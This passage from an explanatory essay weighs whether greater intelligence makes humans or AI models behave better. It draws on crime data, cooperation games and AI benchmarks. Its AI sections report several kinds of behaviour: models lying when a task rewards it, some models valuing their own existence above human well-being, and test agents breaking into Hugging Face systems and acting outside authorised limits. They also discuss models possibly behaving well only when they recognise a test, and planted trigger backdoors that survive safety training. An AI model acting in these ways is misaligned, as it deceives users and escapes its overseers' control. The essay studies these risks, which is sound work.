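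Li and colleagues think this exaggerates how general the change is. They fine-tuned six models on various sets of bad examples, in 12 combinations, and tested them on 822 prompts that a model could answer in an evil way. For each prompt, they measured how far the activity it produced in the original model was from the average activity for the bad examples. The greater the distance, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The average correlation was −0.73, where −1 would mean that greater distance always went with less evil answers. The correlation across individual prompts is probably weaker, because they averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts and used whichever layer of each network gave the best result.

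The form of the examples also mattered. When the researchers put the same content into code instead of ordinary advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half on average. They also compared the directions in which different examples had pushed the models. In one model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. After training on bad medical advice, that model gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the medical direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure code direction raised it to 15.28%. So at least in that model, there was no single direction for bad values that researchers could find and remove.

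Their case against a change of character is less clear. If a model had simply become evil, they argue, its evil shouldn't depend on how close a prompt is to the training examples. On average, the models they instructed to be evil showed almost no such dependence, but individual models differed widely. One of the four, Olmo, had a correlation of −0.66 when it followed the evil instruction and −0.65 after training on insecure code, so the test could not distinguish between the two conditions for that model.

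In another model, the directions for bad medical advice and for unpopular tastes had a similarity of 0.80, although an unpopular taste, such as liking a badly played recorder, isn't immoral. This fits with what Cho and colleagues found. If a model doesn't fully separate bad conduct from other things people dislike, training it towards one may also push it towards the other. Nobody has shown that this is the cause, but if it is, values can change together because the model fails to distinguish them, not because it has learned how they are connected.

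It is also doubtful whether these models have values in the sense that matters most for safety, since benevolence and malice are lasting tendencies. Li and colleagues put eight questions to four of the retrained models, adding one or a few random pieces of text to the end of each question. The additions left the meaning of the questions largely unchanged, but the average evil score for the same question varied by 51 to 74 points out of 100 depending on the added text. If a person's cruelty came and went with a stray word at the end of a sentence, he would seem ill or confused, and it would be hard to say what he wanted.

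## Whether more intelligent people behave better

The usual evidence for a link between intelligence and benevolence comes from people, because researchers have tested the intelligence of many thousands of them and tracked their behavior. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson challenges anyone who denies the link. If intelligence and goals are unrelated in practice, he argues, then education and knowledge can't make anyone a better person. They would only help people get what they already want, so we should hope that everyone with bad goals stays ignorant.

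Aaronson believes that education has improved people's goals as well as their abilities, and credits it with the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. He accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as someone with an IQ of 180 may care mostly about heroin. But he thinks intelligence and good goals diverge that much only when something causes them to. He therefore replaces the orthogonality thesis with a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", which holds that the two are weakly related rather than independent.

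He also calls the Second World War a test of this question, and says the more moral side won partly because it attracted cleverer people. This is weak evidence, because Stalin's Soviet Union was on the winning side and many of the scientists who helped the Allies had fled Nazi persecution.

The point about education is better, but schools teach values as well as skills. If a school makes its pupils kinder, that may be because teachers praise kindness rather than because the pupils reason better. So someone can deny that intelligence improves people's goals and still think that education does. A commenter on the online essay *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* was surprised that academics believed college makes students more ethical, and called the idea "a hypothesis worth testing".

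Even if more intelligent people behave better, they may not have kinder goals. They may understand better that good conduct benefits them, or they may have more money, more schooling and a lower risk of being caught. Their better behavior would directly support Aaronson's view only if it came from kinder goals.

### Intelligence and violent crime

The largest body of data comes from a Swedish study, *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012). It linked military, court and census records for 700,514 men born between 1961 and 1975. The men took an intelligence test at about 18, when the army called them up, and the court records ran to 2009. On a nine-point scale, brothers convicted of violence averaged 3.8 and brothers without such a conviction averaged 5.2, a gap of about 0.7 standard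 deviations.

A poor or chaotic home might both lower a boy's test score and make him violent. Adjusting for family income, whether the mother was single, and town size hardly changed the result, but these are crude measures of a childhood. The researchers therefore also compared brothers, who share much of their upbringing. In the table, more negative numbers mean a stronger link between low scores and convictions.

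| | Link across all the men in the group | Link between brothers | Expected link between brothers if upbringing played no part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full brothers | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.14 to −0.17 |
| Half-brothers raised together | −0.18 | −0.13 | −0.16 to −0.17 |
| Half-brothers raised apart | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.16 to −0.17 |

The last column allows for errors in the test, which weaken the link more when researchers compare brothers. For full brothers, the actual figure is smaller than errors alone would explain, so something in their shared upbringing seems to account for part of the link. Frisell and colleagues conclude that most of the link remains.

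If one man has a 6% chance of a conviction, a man who scored two points lower would have a chance of about 12% by the estimate of −0.19, and about 9% by the estimate from full brothers.

Social class probably can't explain the rest. *Assessing Patterns of Anti-Social and Risky Behaviour in the Millennium Cohort Study* reports that the first meta-analysis of class and crime, a 1978 review of 35 studies, found an average effect of only −0.09. The odds of being caught may matter more. Frisell and colleagues think less able offenders are probably easier to identify and do worse under interrogation. But earlier researchers also found the link between intelligence and crime in self-reported offences, so detection is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

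The brothers may also differ in self-control. Impulsiveness runs in families about as strongly as intelligence does, so comparing brothers can't separate the effects of the two. Court records also can't distinguish kindness from prudence, because a man who refrains from assault out of pity has the same clean record as one who refrains out of fear of prison. The study also left out fraud, which a clever and selfish man might choose over assault.

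### Cooperation when the players will meet again

Researchers can learn more about motives from laboratory games, because they can change the rewards and see whether people's behaviour changes. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos recruited 792 people, mostly students, for *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2016; journal version 2019). The games included the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the main treatment, the researchers gave everyone an intelligence test and then put high and low scorers in separate sessions without explaining the split. Two players who both cooperated earned 48 points each, and two who both cheated earned 25 each. If only one cheated, the cheat got 50 and the other player 12. After each round there was a 75% chance of another with the same partner, so a game lasted four rounds on average.

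The two groups cooperated at similar rates in their first few games. With practice, the high scorers' rate rose to between 80% and 90%, while the low scorers' rate stayed at about 40%. Differences in stakes or in the chance of being caught can't explain this, since everyone played for the same stakes and saw what their partner had done.

The high scorers don't seem to have been kinder, either. They were no more likely to cooperate at the start, or to say afterwards that they had cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice. When a partner cheated, they retaliated at least as often as the low scorers did.

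Proto and colleagues then cut the chance of another round to 50%. Both groups now cooperated little, apart from one session of high scorers. Cooperation had become much less rewarding. Suppose a player thinks the partner is equally likely to cheat every time or to cooperate until cheated. By also cooperating until cheated, the player can expect to earn 27 points more per game than by always cheating if the chance of another round is 75%, but only 4 more if it is 50%.

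The low scorers seem to have struggled mainly with sticking to a plan. They were more likely than high scorers to cheat straight after a round in which both players had cooperated, which gained them 2 points but risked the partner's trust. In a different game, where cheating on a cooperating partner brought no immediate gain, both groups cooperated equally well. The experiment therefore favours the explanation that more intelligent people are better at acting on the fact that cooperation benefits them.

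Other evidence points the same way but is harder to interpret. The online discussion *Higher intelligence correlates with greater cooperation* quotes a 2008 meta-study of repeated prisoner's dilemmas at American universities. It found that students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every additional 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, a college admissions test. However, those universities may also differ in wealth and culture.

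### Cooperation with no later reward

A one-off game tests kindness better than a repeated one, because a selfish player has nothing to gain later by cooperating. Results from one-off games conflict. *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game* reports the finding stated in its title. Its explanation is that human brains evolved when few dealings were anonymous or final, and that more intelligent people are quicker to understand that a laboratory game is both.

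Proto and colleagues describe an experiment by Stephen Burks and others with the opposite result. One player could send money to a stranger, who could then send some back. Players with higher IQs sent more, although a purely selfish person who expected the stranger to be selfish too would send nothing. When deciding what to return, they gave back more to people who had trusted them and less to people who hadn't. This looks like fairness, but the first transfer might also be a bet that the stranger will send money back. Together, the two experiments don't clearly show that intelligence makes people kinder when kindness brings no reward.

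Behaviour outside the laboratory is a little more encouraging. Petrova (2026), in *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving*, reports on a very large study in which people with higher intelligence scores were more likely to vote, give to charity and buy environmentally friendly vehicles. Income could explain part of the difference in donations and cars, since both cost money. Voting is usually free, and a single vote almost never changes the result, so self-interest is a poor explanation for it. Still, people may vote because their friends do or because school taught them that they should.

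### Knowing what is right without doing it

Socrates argued that nobody does wrong knowingly. If he was right, people who understand morality better should behave better. The standard counterexample is people with psychopathy, a personality pattern marked by little empathy or remorse, and often by impulsiveness and manipulation. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) cites work suggesting that people with psychopathy can be highly intelligent and understand moral norms quite well without feeling moved to follow them. Railton also grants that a manipulative person can do well for years.

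More intelligent people score only slightly lower for psychopathy on average. *Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems* (2019), by Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues, pooled earlier studies and found a correlation between intelligence and psychopathy of only about −0.07. Someone whose IQ is one standard deviation above average would be expected to score just 0.07 standard deviations below average for psychopathy. If intelligence brought kinder goals, the difference should be much larger. Even this small difference may not reflect kindness, because some common assessments of psychopathy also count impulsiveness and past crimes.

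Intelligence may even worsen the behavior of people who lack concern for others. Frisell and colleagues mention clinical studies suggesting that among people with psychopathic personalities, the more intelligent may be more inclined to violence, but they doubt that this has much effect on the pattern in the whole population.

Ethics professors provide a different test, because they have practised moral reasoning for years. *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, 2014) surveyed 198 of them, along with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. The questions covered matters such as voting, eating meat, giving to charity, donating blood, answering students' emails and keeping in touch with one's mother. For some of these, the researchers also checked what people did.

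The ethicists had stricter opinions on some questions. About 60% rated regularly eating mammal meat as morally bad, compared with 19% of the professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, a share not reliably different from those in the other groups. The ethicists did not behave clearly better than both other groups on any issue.

This comparison largely removes the effects of income and schooling, since all the participants were professors. But it tests training in ethics, not general intelligence, which was probably high in every group. Some people may also study ethics because they find it hard to behave well, and might have behaved worse without it. Still, if skill at moral reasoning had a strong effect on conduct, the ethicists should have behaved at least somewhat better. The result is some evidence against Aaronson's view that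 knowledge improves people's goals, at least for the kind of knowledge that philosophers teach.

### Does any of this apply to machines?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that some people become kinder as they learn and reflect. In *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*, a supplement to their 2025 book on the danger of superintelligence, they reply that this is true of humans but not necessarily of every mind. They distinguish what an agent wants from what it wants to want. For example, understanding himself better may help a man with a bad temper become kinder because he already wanted to be.

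They expect an AI's preferences about its own preferences to be strange too. It might change as it became more intelligent, but not the way a maturing person does. If it wanted only to build tiny titanium cubes, it would simply get better at building them.

This reply explains how people could improve through reflection even if not every intelligent mind would. The prediction that an AI will have strange preferences about its own preferences needs separate support, because those preferences depend on how developers train the AI. A model that learned from human writing might pick up some of the human wish to be better.

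In an online debate, one participant mocked the idea that a superintelligence would behave well because more intelligent people seem to. Large rockets blow up less often than small ones, he said, but nobody should build one a hundred times bigger than the Saturn V and trust it to be safe. Another participant replied that large rockets are safer because their explosions cost more, so people spend more on testing them, but nobody tests clever brains more thoroughly than other brains. He argued that if intelligence and good goals are unconnected in machines, somebody should explain why they seem to be connected in people.

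The studies suggest that much of the link between intelligence and good behavior in people may come from something other than better goals. In the repeated games, the more intelligent players were better at getting a reward that everyone wanted. The crime figures may partly reflect self-control and the odds of being caught. Most people also start with some sympathy for others and a wish to be liked, so better reasoning helps them act on motives they already have. Better reasoning would not have this effect in a machine without those motives.

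The players in these games also had equal power over each other. A superintelligence might be much more powerful than people, which would weaken the instrumental case for benevolence.

In *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022) found more cooperation overall when high and low scorers on intelligence tests played together than when they played separately. The low scorers earned more in the mixed groups and the high scorers earned less. This is mildly reassuring, since the more intelligent players didn't gain at the others' expense.

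But Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, found that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell when players learned about each other's intelligence. The more intelligent players trusted a partner less if they knew the partner was less able. In another game, the two players did best by coordinating, but each preferred a different outcome. When the difference in rewards was small, the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they liked best. This is probably the closer comparison, because a superintelligence would know that its partners were less able. But the gap between a person and a superintelligence is far larger than the gap between two human players, and no experiment on people can show what happens when the gap is that large.

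### What people expect of smarter machines

Many people seem to expect smarter machines to be more moral. Myers and Everett ran nine experiments with nearly 4,000 participants. In one, participants read that experts had rated either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom as very high or very low in intelligence. They then rated how moral, trustworthy and dangerous the AI or man was likely to be. Participants expected both the intelligent AI and the intelligent man to be more moral than the unintelligent ones.

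They might have meant only that an intelligent machine would understand moral rules. Myers and Everett therefore asked separately about moral competence, such as predicting which actions would have bad results, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid harm. They also told participants to define intelligence roughly as the ability to achieve goals.

In the final experiment, 365 people read that a breakthrough had taken OmegaAI or Tom from very low intelligence to superintelligence. They used a slider to show how much they expected each trait to change. The table gives the average expected increase, measured in standard deviations of the answers.

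| Trait | OmegaAI | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Moral motivation | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Danger | 0.46 | 0.20 |

So participants expected greater intelligence to improve moral motives as well as moral understanding, even under a definition of intelligence that doesn't mention motives. In an earlier experiment, where people rated the agent before and after the change, the increase in moral motivation was larger for the AI (1.07 standard deviations) than for the man (0.56). Myers and Everett suggest that people see morality as natural in humans but think a machine would have to work it out by reasoning. People may also find it harder to imagine a machine being deliberately cruel.

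Some of the effect may come from the starting point. People who read about an AI of very low intelligence may doubt that it can care about anything, and so rate its wish to help as low. Once the AI becomes superintelligent, they may simply find it easier to believe that it has motives.

The answers are evidence about people's intuitions, not about machines, because the participants knew only the few sentences they had read about OmegaAI. Myers and Everett worry that such intuitions could lead people to trust a system because its maker advertises how clever it is. In the final experiment, though, the participants expected the cleverer AI to be more dangerous as well as more trustworthy. Those who expected its motives to improve more tended to expect less danger, while expecting it to understand morality better made no clear difference.

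## Whether more capable AI models behave better

Researchers have also tested AI models directly. The results depend on which of three things a test measures: whether a model knows what people judge right, whether it reasons well about hard cases, and whether it acts on what it knows when a task rewards something else. An accountant may know that hiding a client's debts from a bank is wrong, and may lecture thoughtfully on accountants' duties to the public, but the bank mainly needs to know whether she would still refuse to sign false accounts if the client threatened to leave.

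### Knowing what people judge right

A model doesn't have to be very capable to learn what people judge to be right. Researchers have found patterns of moral content even in small models trained only to predict text, and making models larger seems to add little to this knowledge.

Some evidence comes from *MOREBENCH* (2025), a test built from 1,000 moral dilemmas. In one, someone is deciding whether to eat an unappetising meal that a friend cooked to show she cares. In another, an AI agent could bend the reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Moral philosophy experts wrote 23,018 criteria for judging responses, at least 20 per dilemma. A response can meet many of the criteria just by mentioning something that matters, such as the patients who will rely on a counselling system.

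The researchers tested 14 reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. On average, the final answers met 69% of the criteria about relevant considerations. Five families of models had versions of different sizes, and within each family the best and worst versions differed by only about four percentage points. The largest version did best in only two of the five families. But even the smallest of these models were fairly capable, so the test can't show how much a weak model would miss.

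### Reasoning well about hard cases

The other criteria in *MOREBENCH* cover whether a response explains its steps, makes sensible trade-offs, and gives useful advice without recommending anything illegal or harmful. A response scores 100 if it meets every desirable criterion and no undesirable one, and 0 if it meets every undesirable criterion and no desirable one. A language model marked the responses, and it agreed with the human experts about as closely as the experts agreed with one another. Models' final answers met 85% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice, but 65% of those for weighing considerations logically.

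These scores rose little with scores on other tests, as they should have if general capability brought better moral reasoning. For the reasoning that models wrote before answering, the correlations with tests of mathematics, programming and general reasoning, and with users' ratings, ranged from −0.25 to 0.22. For final answers, they ranged from −0.12 to 0.43. With only 14 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.53 to be statistically significant, so a moderate link could exist without reaching significance.

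Longer responses have more chances to meet a criterion, so whether larger models reason better about morality depends partly on how much one values brevity. When the researchers scored the preliminary reasoning without correcting for length, the largest model did not score highest in any of the five families. When they divided each score by the length of the text, the largest model scored highest in four. The correction is large enough to reverse the order of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 scored 61.3 for about 3,900 characters of reasoning and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 50.9 for about 1,300, but their corrected scores were 15.7 and 40.0. For closed models, the researchers usually saw only a summary of the reasoning, so even the lengths aren't strictly comparable.

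The researchers also looked for a link between how well the models reasoned and which values they favoured. A separate test had ranked 16 values, such as care, justice and truthfulness, by the priority each model gave them when it had to choose. None of the 32 correlations between these ranks and the reasoning scores was statistically significant, although one or two would normally do so by chance. For truthfulness, the correlations were −0.06 and −0.07.

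This is not very surprising, because the designers wanted the test to be neutral between reasonable values. They checked this by asking experts to write good arguments for opposite conclusions, and the two sets received almost the same average score. A model can therefore score higher on the test by reasoning better, without having better values.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced three models' own reasoning with an expert's argument for the opposite choice. The models changed their choice in 81% to 92% of cases. When the expert's argument supported the original choice, they changed it in only 1% to 10%. So the reasoning influenced the models' choices, but a good argument could lead them to either choice.

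Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, used an older measure of moral reasoning, the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. They gave 13 models six dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife, and had other models judge the stage of each explanation. The judging models placed 86% of the explanations in the top two stages. About half of human reasoning is at the fourth stage, where people appeal mainly to rules and social expectations, and only about 20% reaches the top two.

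Larger models tended to score somewhat higher, with a correlation of 0.52 between size and average stage, but the averages ranged only from 5.00 to 6.00. A model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) averaged 5.17, while one with 32 billion had the lowest average. The correlation is also uncertain because there were few models and some developers don't publish their models' sizes.

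Kasat and colleagues also tested whether features of the text, such as length and sentence complexity, predicted the stage. In one analysis, dense, complex writing was associated with higher stages, but in another, none of the eight features tested was a reliable predictor. These features describe a model's style, so they provide little evidence about its capability.

Kasat and colleagues suspect that models have learned to sound principled because their training rewards answers that appeal to rights and dignity. They call this "moral ventriloquism". It would explain why a small model can score nearly as high as a large one. However, the judges were also language models with similar training, so they may have scored answers with such appeals too highly.

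Some models gave high-stage reasons for what the researchers classed as lower-stage choices. This mismatch was largest in three mid-sized models and smallest in two large ones with extra training in reasoning, which might mean that more capable models are more consistent. But the classification seems to treat breaking a rule as the more principled choice, and a person can also refuse to steal on principle. Choosing an option in an imaginary dilemma also has no consequences for a model, so the result doesn't show what the model would do under pressure.

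### Honesty when a task rewards a lie

Many tests of honesty ask factual questions, so a model with more knowledge can score higher without being more honest. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured honesty separately from accuracy. They wrote 1,500 cases, each about a checkable fact. In each case they gave the model a task that encouraged it to say something false, such as drafting a press statement for a client who would prefer to deny the fact. They also asked the model about the fact several times without pressure, to find out what it believed. They counted a lie whenever its statement under pressure contradicted that belief, whether or not the belief was true.

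Ren and colleagues found that ten leading models lied at rates ranging from 27% of cases (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63% (Grok 2). They then compared 27 models by the computing power used to train them. Models trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60), meaning they were more likely to contradict what they believed.

Part of the fall in honesty may come from how the researchers counted lies. A model without a consistent belief about a fact can't contradict it, so the ordinary score doesn't count its answer as a lie. A stronger model could therefore score as less honest than an equally honest weaker one if it has consistent beliefs about more facts.

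| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cases in which it has a clear belief | 500 | 900 |
| Lies, at 40% of those cases | 200 | 360 |
| Honesty score | 80% | 64% |

The stronger model scores lower only because it has more beliefs to contradict. The test also has a normalised score that leaves out cases without a clear belief, but the −0.60 correlation uses the ordinary score. The correlation is therefore good evidence that capability alone doesn't make models honest, but weaker evidence that it makes them dishonest.

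Later results suggest that training matters more than size. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment in which models of similar size and accuracy differed widely in honesty, and better reasoning didn't guarantee honesty. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a developer's account of the risks of its own model, gives that model an honesty score of about 45%, similar to most of the other models tested, though OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3%.

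Researchers can make a model more honest without making it larger. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), they shifted Llama-3.3-70B's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty while it was writing, and its honesty score rose from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%.

A high score on this test doesn't mean a model behaves well in general. In the experiments by Kasat and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b was one of the three models with the largest gaps between the reasons they gave and the choices they made.

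### Whether coherent preferences guide action

A model that acts well under pressure must care about some outcomes more than others, at least in the sense that they reliably affect what it does. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that models develop such preferences as they grow. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then checked how well a single scale of value could account for each model's choices, using the formula

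$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

The left side is the probability that the model chooses outcome x over outcome y. For each outcome, μ is the average value the model places on it, and σ² measures how much that value varies from one answer to the next. Φ, the standard normal distribution function, turns the result into a probability. If μ is 1 for x and 0 for y, and σ² is 0.5 for both, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

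The choices of larger models fitted such a scale better. They also contained fewer cycles, in which a model prefers, for example, tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%.

Coherent preferences can still be bad, like those of a paperclip maximiser. Mazeika and colleagues report that some models valued their own existence above human well-being. Their findings are evidence that more capable models answer more like agents with goals, but they do not show that the goals are better.

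Critics doubt that the answers reveal stable goals. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make similar choices while doing a task, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The broad order of the outcomes stayed much the same, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. For example, a model might treat one life in one region as equal to ten in another when asked directly, but to about 25 when writing an article.

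Trhlik and colleagues also asked the models to compare countries, for example by which had the more interesting culture. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its rankings significantly in 33 of 60 comparisons between tasks, while Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, did so in only 15. The preferences of more capable models may therefore depend more on the task, but five models are too few to establish a trend. A model may also change its answers because it is writing what a typical Reddit user would write.

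A more direct test is whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first worked out the preferences of seven models well enough to predict 94% of the choices they had set aside for checking. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompts came in pairs that were identical except for what a sponsor promised to fund if the model's work won, which was an outcome the model ranked high in one prompt and an outcome it ranked low in the other. Other models judged the work without knowing about the promises.

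| What differed between the two prompts | How often judges preferred the work done under the first condition |
|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome or a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An instruction to make a special effort or none | 76.8% |
| A harmful cause or no cause | 40.5% |

The models could do better work when told to try harder, but promising them an outcome they preferred made no clear difference. A reasonable objection is that many of the outcomes were lives saved in one country or another, so even the low-ranked ones were good. The models may also have treated the sponsor as fictional.

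The models did produce worse work for the harmful causes, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals from the comparison. They had chosen causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose. So some values do affect what models do when a task rewards something else, and these may be the values that developers trained most heavily. But this may not be good behaviour. An employee who objects to a project should say so, and her employer would have reason to worry if she quietly did it badly.

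Other studies suggest that researchers should look at models' actions and not rely on their stated preferences. Zhou and Ackerman describe work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), models chose between actions with uncertain results. Preferences inferred from those choices described the models' later actions much better than their stated preferences did.

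### Two events of 2026 and developers' own tests

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them. In September, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

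Both events show that some of the most capable models yet built will act outside their limits when a task gives them a reason to, so great capability doesn't guarantee good conduct. But two events can't establish a trend, and OpenAI's decision doesn't show whether GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than earlier models or only worse than its developer required.

A break-in also requires skill. Suppose that a weaker and a stronger agent both try to break into a computer in 2% of tests. If the weaker one always fails and the stronger one succeeds half the time, only the stronger one will cause incidents. Incidents would then rise with capability even though both agents were equally inclined to try. To find out whether more capable models behave worse, researchers have to count all attempts, including failed ones. More capable models may still be more dangerous, since a successful break-in does more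 harm than a failed one.

Some results from developers' tests are more encouraging. In early 2025, Ren and colleagues found that no leading model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. The 88.3% score for gpt-oss-120b is far higher, though the two reports may count evasive answers differently. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) lists studies from before 2026 that point the same way. In one, models trained on human feedback became harder to provoke into bad behaviour as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, while models without that training showed no such trend.

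Developers usually publish such tests in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. A better score may mean that the model behaves better in general, or only in that test. Trhlik and colleagues point to a recent card from Anthropic in which a model's preferences changed substantially depending on who asked and how. Canale adds that larger models seem to be better at telling a test from real use, so some may behave well only when they recognise a test.

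### More capable models also get different training

The main difficulty with nearly all of this evidence is that developers train their models differently. A company that spends heavily on its best model usually also spends more on training it to behave well. The table gives invented honesty scores for a small and a large model after different amounts of this training.

| | Little training in good conduct | A lot of training in good conduct |
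|---|---|---|
| Small model | 60% | 90% |
| Large model | 50% | 85% |

Suppose the company releases only the small model with little training, which scores 60% on honesty, and the large model with a lot of training, which scores 85%. The whole improvement comes from the extra training, because the large model is less honest than the small one at either level of training. But the public sees only these two scores, so greater capability appears to have made the model more honest.

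Training can also make capability look harmful. Developers train their most capable models to complete long and difficult tasks, and a model rewarded for finishing can learn to cheat. Experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that a model that learns to cheat may then behave badly elsewhere. If the most capable models get the most training of this kind, they may behave worse because of the rewards rather than their capability. A correlation between capability and behavior, in either direction, therefore doesn't show the effect of capability itself. Ren and colleagues similarly attribute high honesty scores in their own results largely to design decisions and fine-tuning.

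Comparing models from one family removes some of these differences, but whether larger models behave better still depends on which behaviour is measured. Canale cites a study of two image-reading models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 7 and 72 billion parameters. The larger one relied much less on shortcuts from the wording of a question (4.7% against 27.5%), but scored higher on a measure of sycophancy about images (95.3% against 72.4%). In another study, developers used a lie detector while training Llama models, and the rate of undetected deception fell from 34% in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. That result held only if the detector was fairly reliable.

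### Giving models of different sizes the same training

A better experiment would start with several sizes of one model, all trained on the same data. Researchers would copy each size and give the copies no training in good conduct, a little, or a lot, using the same examples at every size. They would then test each copy's knowledge, reasoning, and behavior when a task rewarded cheating. Repeating the training several times would show how much of any difference was due to chance.

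Canale has made a start on this with seven Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. He applied one training recipe at every size for each fault that he wanted to correct, and measured how much computing power it took to bring the fault below a fixed level. He describes the results with the formula

$$B(N) = a\,N^{\alpha}$$

B is the computing power needed to correct the fault, N is the size of the model, and a is a constant. If α is below 1, B grows more slowly than N. The last two columns of the table follow from the formula, assuming that a model ten times as large needs ten times as much computing power for each training example.

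| Fault | α | Computing power for a model ten times as large | Examples for a model ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing false answers | −0.05 | 0.9 times | 0.09 times |
| Stating risky aims, such as seeking power | 0.48 | 3 times | 0.3 times |
| Agreeing with whatever the user believes | 0.89 | 7.8 times | 0.8 times |

Larger models needed far fewer examples to stop choosing false answers, and fewer to stop stating risky aims. But both tests only measure what a model says when asked a question with two possible answers. Larger models also know more facts to begin with, and their advantage on false answers is much smaller if each model's target depends on how many errors it made at the start.

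Agreeing with the user is closer to acting under pressure, and here larger models did better by so little that Canale classes the result as undetermined. He also planted in five models a bad behaviour that appeared only after a certain trigger. A few hundred examples at most removed it when he knew the trigger, but it survived in four of the five models when he used general safety training without knowing the trigger. A model could therefore behave well in every test its developers think of and still behave badly in a situation they did not test.

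The study is a pilot by one researcher, and most of it covers a single family of models. Models of different sizes also differed somewhat in design and earlier training, and the effort needed to correct two of the faults rose faster among the largest models, so the trends may not continue. "The same training" can also mean several things. In earlier experiments on text classifiers, which Canale reanalysed, researchers gave the smallest model 60 rounds of training and the largest only 5, so that every size would use a similar amount of computing power.

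If larger models learn good conduct from fewer examples, they may just learn everything faster. Canale lists a study in which larger models, up to 72 billion parameters, were also more susceptible to harmful examples hidden in their training data. A full experiment should therefore train some copies on the same number of examples of bad conduct. If the larger models learned those faster too, capability would strengthen whatever values the training taught, good or bad.
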